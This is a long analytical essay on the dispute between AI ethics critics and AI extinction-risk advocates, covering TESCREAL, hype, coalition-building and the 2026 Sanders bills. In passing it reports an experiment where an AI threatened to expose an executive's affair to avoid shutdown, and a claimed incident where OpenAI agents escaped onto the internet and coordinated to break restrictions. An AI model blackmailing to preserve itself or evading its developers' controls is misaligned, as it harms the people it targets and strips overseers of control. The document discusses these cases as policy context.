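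Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* excerpts an interview in which Meredith Whittaker lists low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and countries close to climate catastrophe among those already at risk. She argues that waiting for a threat that also includes the most privileged person in the world implies that the earlier threats did not matter. Gebru encountered this way of thinking in 2015, when she asked Elon Musk why he worried more about AI than about climate change. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that Musk said climate change would not kill every single human but AI could.

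A threshold of total extinction does exclude disasters that kill millions. Safety advocates can point out that extinction would kill the poor along with the rich. That is a good reason to care about extinction, but it doesn't justify ignoring smaller disasters.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Émile Torres object to the ideas the safety camp grew out of. They call these ideas the TESCREAL bundle, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of the older movements hope to improve human beings with technology, merge them with machines or spread them through space. Rationalism grew up around online forums about clear thinking, where AI became a central worry. According to the explainer site Globaia, singularitarians expect a self-improving AI to cause a rupture in history, which Ray Kurzweil dates to 2045. The site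 lists Eliezer Yudkowsky as another leading singularitarian.

Gebru and Torres go beyond the comparison with religion and trace the bundle back to eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by selective breeding, through transhumanists such as the biologist Julian Huxley. Truthdig published a public conversation between the two, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, in a series on eugenics in the twenty-first century. They argue that the same network of people, money and ideas produced both the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do whatever people can, and the fear of it. Gebru told Duran that the "coded message" of this shared creed is that the machine will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they don't.

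If the critics are right, an alliance against dangerous AI would include people who still want to build superintelligence. Even the Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition on superintelligence is conditional. Maréchal called the movement "pro post-human" after Hanna joked that it describes itself as "pro-human".

An essay from the Social Science Research Council likewise treats predictions of an AI apocalypse as a new version of an old prophecy, more interesting as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties" than as a guide to policy. But the origin of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. Gebru and Torres may explain why certain people found the idea of superintelligence attractive in the 1990s. Whether engineers could correct a machine far cleverer than they are depends on the machine, and someone who has never heard of extropianism can still ask that question.

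The bundle also groups political opponents together, since accelerationists share intellectual roots with people who want governments to ban the most advanced AI. Maréchal concedes that effective altruists are "beefing with the tech right" and that some have something resembling a moral compass, but she thinks progressives are foolish to treat an enemy's enemy as a friend.

The engineering part of the TESCREAL argument is close to the safety camp's own view. An engineer can test a bridge because its purpose determines what loads it must carry. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test an AGI in this way, because its makers intend it for everything, and they want developers to build systems with a defined purpose. Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that her model is Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that makes tools for language revitalisation. On the safety side,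 Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also wants the benefits of AI without superintelligence.

Hanna sees a remaining difference, arguing that Tegmark would not object to the companies' concentrated power if they gave up only superintelligence. That is unfair to the institute, whose published position opposes monopolies and mass surveillance. Still, her argument suggests that an ethics partner could ask for limits on the companies that would apply even if superintelligence never came.

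### Warnings as advertising

A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers that the product is powerful. Bender told the BBC in 2026 that such warnings are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). She said they draw attention to a machine that might destroy humanity and away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) adds data centres and AI weapons to the harms that the warnings obscure.

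Quanta Magazine (2026) gives an example of how a frightening story can mislead. In the system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's training and failures, OpenAI reported an alarming episode but left out the prompts and interventions people had used to produce it. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and the magazine suspects that they make their products sound frightening because this is "the best advertising money can't buy".

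Critics think the warnings also help companies avoid responsibility. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves in order to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

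Critics turned this argument on Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime ally of American unions, when he warned about AI. In December 2025 he published an article about AI's effects on the economy, warfare, the environment and children, as well as its existential danger. Muldowney (2025), in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, accused him of still spreading the industry's message. In March 2026 Sanders released a video of himself questioning Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about privacy. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026), which put the video's audience at more than two million, objected that a chatbot has no secrets to reveal and tends to agree with whoever is asking.

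"At this point, Bernie's job seems to be lobbying for Anthropic," Gebru wrote of the video. When his supporters protested, she accepted that privacy was a real problem but described a long-running "corporate psyop". Sanders was discussing a present harm and treating a company's product as an expert witness, so her complaint had little to do with extinction. In a Guardian column that May, which Tafani excerpts in *when you talk about these systems as conscious*, Gebru explained why she thinks such praise is valuable. OpenAI began by presenting itself as a non-profit that would save people from dangerous machines, and Anthropic presents itself as a benevolent safety company. In her view, anyone who describes the machines as conscious therefore promotes both companies.

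The obvious reply to the charge that such warnings are advertising is that Sanders wants to ban what these companies hope to build. *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* calls for progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence. Hubinger's warning also works poorly as publicity, because he added that his own employer had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Within about two days, Fortune reported, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty.

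Some AI safety advocates also criticize the companies harshly. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety policy and opposing strong regulation while claiming to support oversight. It concludes that the company's real purpose is commercial and strategic.

These examples show that many of the warnings are sincere, but sincere warnings can still help to sell a product, even unintentionally. It therefore matters which rules follow. On 29 September 2026, after weeks of warnings from AI executives, President Trump and several of those executives signed a voluntary safety standard at the White House. 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's interview with Gebru, recounts the signing and includes her demand that companies not use "model out of control" as an excuse. The outcome fits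 her account of what the companies want. It is weaker evidence that the warnings helped them get it, because a government that dislikes regulation might have settled for a voluntary standard without the warnings.

A critic of the industry illustrated the point about responsibility in *WIRED*, in a passage that Moskovitz (2026) shared, by saying that when a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly, not why it "decided" to fall. This is a sound rule for liability, and safety groups that want developers to pay for accidents should accept it. But investigators also ask why the bridge fell, because they need the cause to prove negligence and to build a better bridge. Likewise, research into an AI system's behaviour can strengthen the case against a company that admits it does not understand the system.

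Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) responds from the left to people who dismiss warnings about AI as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so benefits its owners. It argues that the exaggeration and the danger are both real, and that unions and state regulation should confront the danger together, without treating whistleblowers as agents of the industry.

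### What stronger AI changes

The critics' claim that the danger is only hype depends partly on what AI can do, and it has become much weaker as AI has improved. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, the best score in late 2023 was about 2 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9 per cent in 2026. Hanna objects that narrow tests are poor evidence about real work, and Bender says the answers may have been in the training data. Both problems can inflate a score, but they don't explain why the leading companies now use AI to write most of their code, which is real work. Bender still predicts that superintelligence will never arrive, but the slogan that AI merely completes sentences no longer describes these systems.

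A system can also do damage without understanding anything. On the May podcast, Bender described AI agents as text generators that people connect to other software, which leads to random actions in the world. She meant to make agents sound less impressive, but agents that fit her description can still cause serious accidents, because an agent with access to a bank account can empty it without having a mind. The same applies to an experiment that Tegmark described to Sanders, in which an AI tried to avoid being shut down by threatening to expose an executive's affair. Bender called it "interactive fiction", and the situation was invented, but a model that writes a blackmail letter in a story could also send one if someone gave it a real email account.

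Greater ability does not by itself show that AI will escape human control, let alone that humanity will die out. It also does not refute the critics' argument about power, and in one respect strengthens it. If Gebru has underestimated the technology, her question about who controls it is more urgent, because a company whose systems can do much of a programmer's job has more influence over workers and governments than one that sells a novelty. True claims about what AI can do also attract investors at least as well as false ones.

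### What the critics mean by co-optation

These critics say co-optation begins with concepts such as "safety", which to an engineer covers ordinary faults as well as disasters. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that from its first safety policy Anthropic focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current technology, such as everyday chatbot errors, while using a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Talk of present harm can also be used to introduce a different concern. Hanna complained that at a panel on existential risk that Sanders hosted in spring 2026, he mentioned data centres and labour in asides and spent most of the time on doom. The open letter of March 2023 had already cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support of a campaign that the paper's authors rejected.

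The second grievance is money. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, directed to AI safety research. They also describe how one of the foundation's fellowships placed an adviser in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Maréchal says effective altruists are now paying for congressional campaigns, fellowships and think tanks, which gives people in Washington a motive to find an alliance reasonable. The complaint is partly about scale, because a partner that pays for the staff and the meetings can choose the agenda without silencing the other.

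The critics also believe the safety camp draws political attention away from other AI issues. Hanna's example is SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. She says it crowded out policy on discrimination, labour, copyright and data transparency. Her claim is too strong as stated, because the governor signed a law on training data transparency in the same month as the veto. Bender points to the Senate's 2023 AI forums, one of which dealt entirely with extreme risks, though the other eight had other subjects.

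Critics differ on what would count as good faith. Loi and colleagues set terms that a safety group could meet. They accept that future people matter and are willing to borrow forecasting methods, as long as quantification does not lead people to overlook justice and autonomy. In return, they want longtermists to give up calculations that let a tiny chance of extinction outweigh everything else, and they want affected communities to take part in decisions. Gebru wants AI research to be funded by sources other than corporations and the military, and existing laws to apply to the companies. Maréchal wants people who warn about AI to blame those who build it and profit from it, as people do with nuclear weapons, rather than the machine itself.

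Safety advocates could accept nearly all of these demands and still fear extinction. Some already support liability for developers, and a group that refused money from AI laboratories would lose income but could still make the same arguments. The exception is the demand behind Maréchal's refusal in May, that advocates admit the danger is imaginary. Work on present harms cannot satisfy that demand.

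## Scholars who favour cooperation without agreement

Several scholars think the two camps can act together on chosen measures while still disagreeing about which risk matters most. For example, people can support independent audits of AI systems without deciding whether superintelligence will ever exist. This kind of cooperation doesn't require the admission that Maréchal demands. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour a version they call critical bridging, which keeps the remaining disagreements in the open.

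### What "near-term" and "long-term" conflate

Part of the dispute comes from imprecise terms. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers who used "near-term" and "long-term" were mixing four dimensions, each a matter of degree. Two of them, capabilities and impacts, are about time: how advanced the AI is, and how far ahead its effects on society lie. The other two, certainty and extremity, are closer to motives, since some researchers prefer problems they already understand and others prefer problems that could do the most damage.

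Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project that fits neither the "AI safety" nor the "AI ethics" label well. The project's researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own. They trained one model on the rules that won enough support and another on Anthropic's rules. The two models performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's rules was slightly less biased on a standard test.

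| Dimension | What it asks | Where the chatbot project falls |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced is the AI? | Current systems |
| Impacts | How far ahead are the effects? | Immediate for biased answers, distant for the question of who writes the rules |
| Certainty | How well do people understand the problem? | Well for bias, which a test can measure; poorly for whether such rules would hold in far more capable systems |
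| Extremity | How large could the harm be? | Moderate for a biased chatbot, very large if the same method had to control a dangerous system |

An ethics researcher might value this project because it reduced bias, and a safety researcher because it tested a way of shaping a model's behaviour.

Researchers who rely on the labels can answer an argument nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's warning had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the danger was important and feasible at the time.

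The labels can also hide gaps in research. Prunkl and Whittlestone plotted research groups by how advanced the AI they studied was and how soon its effects would occur. The AI Now Institute fell in the corner for current systems and immediate effects, while the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford mostly studied the distant effects of both current and advanced systems. Researchers had neglected questions about the lasting effects of existing AI, such as whether today's algorithms could make inequality irreversible, and Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own work in that area.

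Some disagreements remain even when the terms are clearer. A researcher who believes that the worst-off people come first will study social justice no matter how likely a catastrophe is. The AI scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A funder who accepts that comparison will not pay for research on extinction, even if researchers define the term more precisely.

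### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of cooperation an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without settling the deepest reasons for it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he argued that law is possible among people who disagree about basic values because they often reach such agreements. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature, another because it keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine, but all three can support the same law.

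The US Sentencing Commission faced this problem when it wrote guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged it to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but its members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted the sentences that would best deter crime, but no evidence linked small changes in a sentence to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on a general theory and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had been giving.

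Sunstein argues that such agreements keep the peace because the losers in a case "lose a decision, but not the world". Nobody has rejected their whole philosophy, and they may win next time. This is less reassuring for AI, because a safety advocate who expects only one chance to build superintelligence safely can't count on a next time. Unlike judges, who have to decide the case in front of them, campaigners can also walk away.

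Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought the idea to AI policy two years before the quarrel became public. They recommend it where two conditions hold: the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon, and some shared practical problem is urgent. They suggested four subjects:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- military AI
- disinformation
- technology that lets governments or companies steer what people think

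People worried about present harms and people worried about the far future might both want to restrict the use of AI to steer opinion. The first group might object that companies already profit from it, while the second might fear that one generation could use it to make its own values permanent. The best evidence that such cooperation can work comes from military AI, where activists and lawyers with both kinds of concern, including the Future of Life Institute, had already campaigned together for years.

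Stix and Maas also cite three historical cases. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on standards for recombinant DNA research. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think the researchers missed a chance to get politicians interested in developing the technology responsibly. Three selected cases can't show that unity caused the successes. Unlike the two AI camps, the missile-defence scientists also agreed on what they opposed.

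Such an agreement is most stable when it names a specific measure and each side's reasons for wanting it are likely to last. Stix and Maas describe three ways it can fail. It can be brittle, because the partners never worked out where their agreement ends and a new kind of AI may take them past that point. It can come too early and cut off a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. It can also rest only on a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas call such a vague agreement the worst of both worlds, because it discourages debate about principles and produces no policy.

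Their case for setting the dispute aside also depends on it being hard to resolve. Part of the dispute has become easier to resolve since 2021, because AI systems now do work that sceptics thought was far off. So it no longer makes sense to postpone every question about what AI can do.

### Plural views and a shared list of risks

Bristow and colleagues worry more about people sorting themselves into two opposed groups than about particular laws. Political scientists have found that such sorting makes conflicts more likely to escalate, because fewer people hold a mixture of views and each group finds it easier to stereotype the other. Many people hold a mixture of views on AI. They disagree about whether open-source models are dangerous, whether anyone can measure intelligence and whether a race between countries is inevitable, and their answers don't all follow from the camp they are nearest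 to. Security professionals, open-source developers and people in poorer countries have concerns that neither camp represents well.

Bristow and colleagues propose five remedies:

1. Institutions can give different risks to different departments.
2. People from many backgrounds can work on joint projects.
3. Researchers can test disputed claims, such as whether the two causes really compete for attention.
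4. Individuals can act as "surprising validators" by saying publicly when the other side is right.
5. The public can have a say in how companies design AI.

The fourth remedy costs no money but may damage a scholar's reputation. When Bristow and colleagues thanked people for commenting on their own drafts, they did not name them because the topic was so sensitive.

Bristow and colleagues accept that some of the differences are real. They trace the dispute partly to safety researchers expecting people to build systems nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. That difference affects how much money each side wants to spend and which laws it considers proportionate. Bristow and colleagues also acknowledge that some people reject bridge-building altogether. They believe these people are a minority, but give no figures.

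Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, think ordinary risk management could handle the dispute. Companies often plot risks on a grid of likelihood against impact. Sætra and Danaher tentatively put extinction through runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. A manager then decides whether to tolerate each risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 demand for a six-month pause was a call to terminate, at least temporarily. A government could instead acknowledge the warning about extinction but tolerate the risk for now.

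Two principles keep managers from focusing on one risk and neglecting the rest. Proportionality means that the effort put into a risk should match its size, and alignment means that managers should consider all the risks together. Sætra and Danaher compare the two camps to two executives at a chemical company. One worries about spills and the other about whether a business that emits so much carbon can survive, and a competent board would plan for both.

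But the executives answer to the same board, which can set a budget and end the argument, while the two camps have no such board. The camps would also disagree about where to place the risks on the grid, because someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade would not put extinction under low likelihood. Sætra and Danaher accept that a full analysis could place the risks very differently. They also doubt that critics such as Bender and Gebru would fill in a grid at all, since these critics suspect that people who talk of existential risk have a more sinister agenda. The grid would be most useful to people who already accept that both risks belong on it, for example in a government department that has to divide its staff between them.

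### A common opponent

In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Georgetown University researchers Arnold and Toner (2024) argued that the camps had a more practical reason to cooperate, because both were losing. "Doomers" and "ethicists", they said, were attacking each other while technology companies lobbied against regulation of any kind. One investor's manifesto listed existential risk and tech ethics together under the heading "The Enemy". Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, but most had made no progress.

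Arnold and Toner propose measures that each camp could want for its own reasons. The government would hire more people who understand AI and pay for better ways of measuring what AI can do. Independent auditors would check AI companies, and a public board would oversee the auditors, as one already oversees firms that audit company accounts. Federal agencies could start by buying certain AI systems only if an auditor had certified them. The authorities would investigate and record accidents, and developers of high-stakes systems would disclose information such as their training data and test results. Developers of unreasonably risky AI would be liable for the damage it caused. The Center for AI Safety had already endorsed liability on similar grounds.

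It is less clear that the feud explains why the bills failed. The companies had money and lobbyists, and they warned that regulation would hand the lead to China, an argument that persuades many legislators whether or not the companies' opponents are united. Still, if joint action makes a law somewhat more likely and requires little of each camp, both have a reason to try it.

### An opening from the ethics side

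Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson had set out terms for cooperation a year earlier, in a July 2023 *Science* editorial titled "AI safety on whose terms?". Both had criticised the emphasis on extinction. Lazar co-wrote a reply to the statement of May 2023, and Nelson signed the response from the FAccT community. Lazar and Nelson wrote, in a passage quoted in Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2024), that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the "current and potential dangers of advanced AI". Such an approach considers an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it.

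Lazar and Nelson kept the word "safety" and accepted that it covers future dangers. But according to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they considered the prevailing technical agenda insufficient to hold AI companies accountable, and they wanted the values of many different groups to count. A safety group could not satisfy them just by adding bias to its list of technical problems.

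In November 2023 Lazar helped bring researchers from both camps together for the two-day Stanford workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe. There Dylan Hadfield-Mennell, a computer scientist at MIT, used a result from technical safety research to argue for including more people. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that maximises an incomplete measure of what a person wants eventually makes that person arbitrarily worse off, because it takes resources from whatever the measure omits. Hadfield-Mennell applied this result to groups whose interests are omitted. If a recommender system ignores what one group cares about, he argued, it ends up harming that group as well as failing to benefit it.

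The same proof supports both camps' concerns, which links them more strongly than a shared slogan would. But the proof assumes that the things people care about are independent of one another. If an excluded group's welfare rises along with everyone else's, the harm may not occur.

Other participants asked who would be in charge. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued that powerful institutions decide even what counts as a risk, and that people in poorer countries supply cheap labour for AI but have little say in judging it. When researchers from Google DeepMind described focus groups with women and ethnic minorities in the United States, the audience asked whether a leading AI developer could make such a process legitimate. Some also worried that companies would shape safety evaluations to suit their profits. The two days of discussion were shared work on a small scale. According to the report,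 much safety research notably leaves out community advocacy groups.

### Where an agreed measure can come apart

If both camps backed a law requiring independent audits of AI, they would still have to decide which systems it covers. Arnold and Toner want disclosure for systems that affect people's rights or safety, including the most capable models, a scope broad enough for both camps. But if legislators narrowed the law to the most capable models, a welfare agency's risk-scoring program would not have to be audited, and the ethics camp would have helped pass a law that served the safety camp's priorities instead of its own.

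The word "safety" makes such a result easier to miss. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, points out that the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights counted discrimination as a safety problem, but many people who used the word later did not. In 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to the "full spectrum" of AI risk. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected that her speech still tied policy to "safe AI", even though it named present harms.

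Enforcement would divide the partners for a different reason. A company can often correct a biased program after release and compensate the people it harmed, so an ethics group might settle for published results and a right to sue. A safety group that fears an irreversible loss of control needs a regulator who can stop a release. It may also want to keep some test results secret, such as those that explain how to make a weapon, while the ethics group wants them public. Even the liability rule that both camps support "in broad strokes" depends on what "unreasonably risky" means. Sunstein observed that legislators often agree on words like "reasonable" and leave officials who took no part in the agreement to decide what they mean.

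The oversight board's officials would therefore decide much of what the two camps had left open. A board of engineers might approve tests for dangerous capabilities and leave discrimination to the courts, while a board of civil rights lawyers might do the reverse. Reserving seats for both would help, but the members would still have to divide one budget, so they would argue about priorities again.

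The partners can avoid some of this by agreeing on which systems are covered, what the penalties are and who gets seats before they announce anything. But that gives each side more to refuse, so they would reach fewer agreements.

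## Safety advocates who doubt the combined message

Safety advocates had wanted a pause in AI development since the open letter of March 2023. On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the best-known politicians on the American left, proposed one. Their AI Data Center Moratorium Act would stop companies from building the large computing sites that train and run AI models. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders's office called this "a reasonable pause" to ensure "the safety of humanity".

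Some people who share Sanders's fear of superintelligence thought the bill would hurt their cause. Most of their objections apply to any campaign that warns of both present harms and extinction.

### One warning on a long list

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws that:

- make the federal government approve AI products before release, so that they do not threaten families' health, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
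- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public
- stop new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, deny them subsidies, and require local consent and union jobs

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the non-profit Public Knowledge, called the bill a "progressive policy grab bag" in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Purser argued that tackling so many problems with one unwieldy remedy makes Congress less likely to solve any of them.

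Only the first condition deals with catastrophe, and it puts humanity's future after health and civil rights. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, had predicted this kind of dilution in September 2025. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argued that a popular campaign would have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, and could end up as an "everything bagel of populist commitments".

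He explains this by saying that campaigners against extinction risk have nothing to count. Road safety campaigners can track deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits when the figures justify it. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so supporters drift towards causes where they can see results. Mass movements also struggle to change their demands. If thousands of people had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, their demand would be unworkable by now.

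A long list can also help the warning reach new people. One reader replied to Purser that the bill introduces people worried about jobs or the environment to the larger dangers of AI, and that they might listen because it also addresses their concerns. That is plausible, but it doesn't answer Leicht's point about results, because residents who stop a data centre know they have won and may then stop campaigning.

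### Campaigning on one fear while holding another

A campaigner who believes that AI has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone may still spend the year talking about electricity bills. Even if everything the campaigner says about the bills is true, residents who later learn of this belief may feel used, and critics who already suspected co-optation will have an example to cite.

Purser noticed that Sanders presented the moratorium differently in his statement and in the bill. The February 2026 statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, begins with land, water and electricity costs, then, by Purser's account, covers jobs and finally AI safety. The bill opens with warnings from AI experts and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Purser concluded that the moratorium's real basis was opposition to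 local construction.

Omaar, an opponent of the bill, drew a harsher conclusion in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, accusing the sponsors of choosing the moratorium first and then gathering enough "disparate fears" to build support for it.

Sanders has been open about his views, however. In a video quoted in *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, he described the fear that superintelligent AI could "pose an existential threat to the entire human race" and called such concerns very serious. The objection is stronger against organisations that advertise about children and jobs while their main demand is a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute publishes both the advertisements and the demand, but someone who sees only the advertisements may not know about the ban.

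Leicht warns that the partners can suffer too, because politicians who learn that a well-funded safety group organised a popular campaign may dismiss all public concern about AI as manufactured, including concern that arose on its own.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts more than 800 community groups in 49 states organising against data centres. Advocates can open with what those groups care about and still be candid if they then say which danger worries them most. Message tests can show which opening is most persuasive, but not whether the audience would feel deceived on hearing the rest.

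### When the remedies conflict

Some measures reduce one camp's main danger by making the other's worse. Tech Policy Press' *The age of AI anxiety and the hope of democratic resistance* lists licences for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, among the safety camp's demands. If thirty laboratories are racing, none of them can easily spend six months on extra testing, and inspectors will struggle to watch them all. Three licensed laboratories would be easier to inspect and could more easily agree to slow down. But those three would control the technology, and the law would keep out competitors. Sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count corporate concentration among the harms that matter most now.

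The conflict also exists within the safety camp, because a few powerful companies could misuse advanced AI themselves. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht considers it fortunate that several private companies lead the field, because they have to compete for staff and customers. Regulators could try to limit the licensed companies' market power, but breaking one company into three might restart the race.

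Keeping powerful models off the market can also be counterproductive, according to Leicht, even if it looks like a success for both camps. It would protect the public from a faulty chatbot, but the company could still use the model internally, where outsiders would know less about it.

Opponents of data centres and opponents of superintelligence can oppose the same building but want different things. If a company moves a planned data centre abroad, the town keeps its water, but the move achieves nothing for those who fear superintelligence and may put the computers beyond the reach of American regulators. Purser points out that when Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022, construction continued elsewhere in the region, and American companies have since committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

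### The junior partner

Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* (2026) predicts that the safety camp, which it calls a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, will give way if the partners' aims collide. The newsletter takes the argument from Leicht, who points out that nearly every other interest in the coalition has a bigger lobby and more voters.

Leicht expects the weakness to matter when legislators settle the details. A pause needs votes from people worried about jobs, wealth, the environment and extinction, and whoever brings the most votes can protect their own clauses. The sponsors also want a success before the next presidential primaries, so they will postpone whatever takes longest. Safety advocates might get a pause without the export ban, or limits on releasing models without limits on developing them.

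He thinks such a partial victory would be worse than none, because if only the United States paused, money, chips and talent would eventually move to other countries, and democracies would have less control over the technology. Preventing that requires an enforceable treaty, which is the slowest part to negotiate and so the easiest to postpone. A mixed coalition had already helped defend state AI laws against Congress, but opponents can block a proposal without agreeing on a replacement.

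The moratorium bill supports part of this forecast. Its safety condition requires the government to approve products before release, so a company could keep developing a dangerous system without selling it. The construction ban would also leave the company's existing data centres running.

The sponsors' language also differed. Sanders used "existential" to mean a threat to all of humanity. At the launch, Ocasio-Cortez spoke of surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills, and then of "the existential harm AI poses to our society". Transformer compared Ocasio-Cortez's wording to Kamala Harris's 2023 use of "existential" for severe present harms, and asked whether the left would still care about extinction once Ocasio-Cortez succeeded Sanders as its leader.

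Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. In the list of what unsafe AI products might threaten, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has "long-term economic and social stability" where Sanders's announcement had "the future of humanity". The change suggests which concerns her office thought the public should hear about. But the bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), still includes extinction, with both the original phrase and Hinton's estimate.

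The distrust is mutual. Transformer reports that Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people more committed to a pause. Safety advocates have opposed progressives in primaries in North Carolina and California. They could therefore join the populists, lose most of the policy arguments and still be suspected of serving the companies.

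### What happened in September 2026

Sanders's next bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, was much closer to what the safety camp wanted. He and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), this made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

| | Data Center Moratorium Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
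|---|---|---|
| What it would stop | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI development temporarily |
| What would end the temporary ban | Laws on product safety, jobs, wealth, energy prices, the environment and local consent | A new federal regulator with safety rules and a process for reviewing models |
| What the government would check | Products before release | Frontier systems at every stage |
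| Other countries | No AI hardware for countries without comparable laws | International agreements and export controls |

The sponsors' summary of the second bill contains no labour or environmental conditions. Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and the rules would cover systems that a company never releases. This counts against the junior-partner forecast, although Ocasio-Cortez did not co-sponsor this bill and neither bill has become law.

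Recent events may have changed Sanders's priorities more than coalition politics did. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office's announcement, cites recent cases in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. In one, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

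The bill's definition of superintelligence is also a weakness. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the senator's office, defines the term partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That threshold is far below the superhuman machine that Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared, and some existing models might already meet it.

On 15 September the Future of Life Institute brought the populist left and right together at its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Sanders spoke, followed by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) also lists union leaders, bereaved parents, clergy and actors on the programme. Another announced speaker was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

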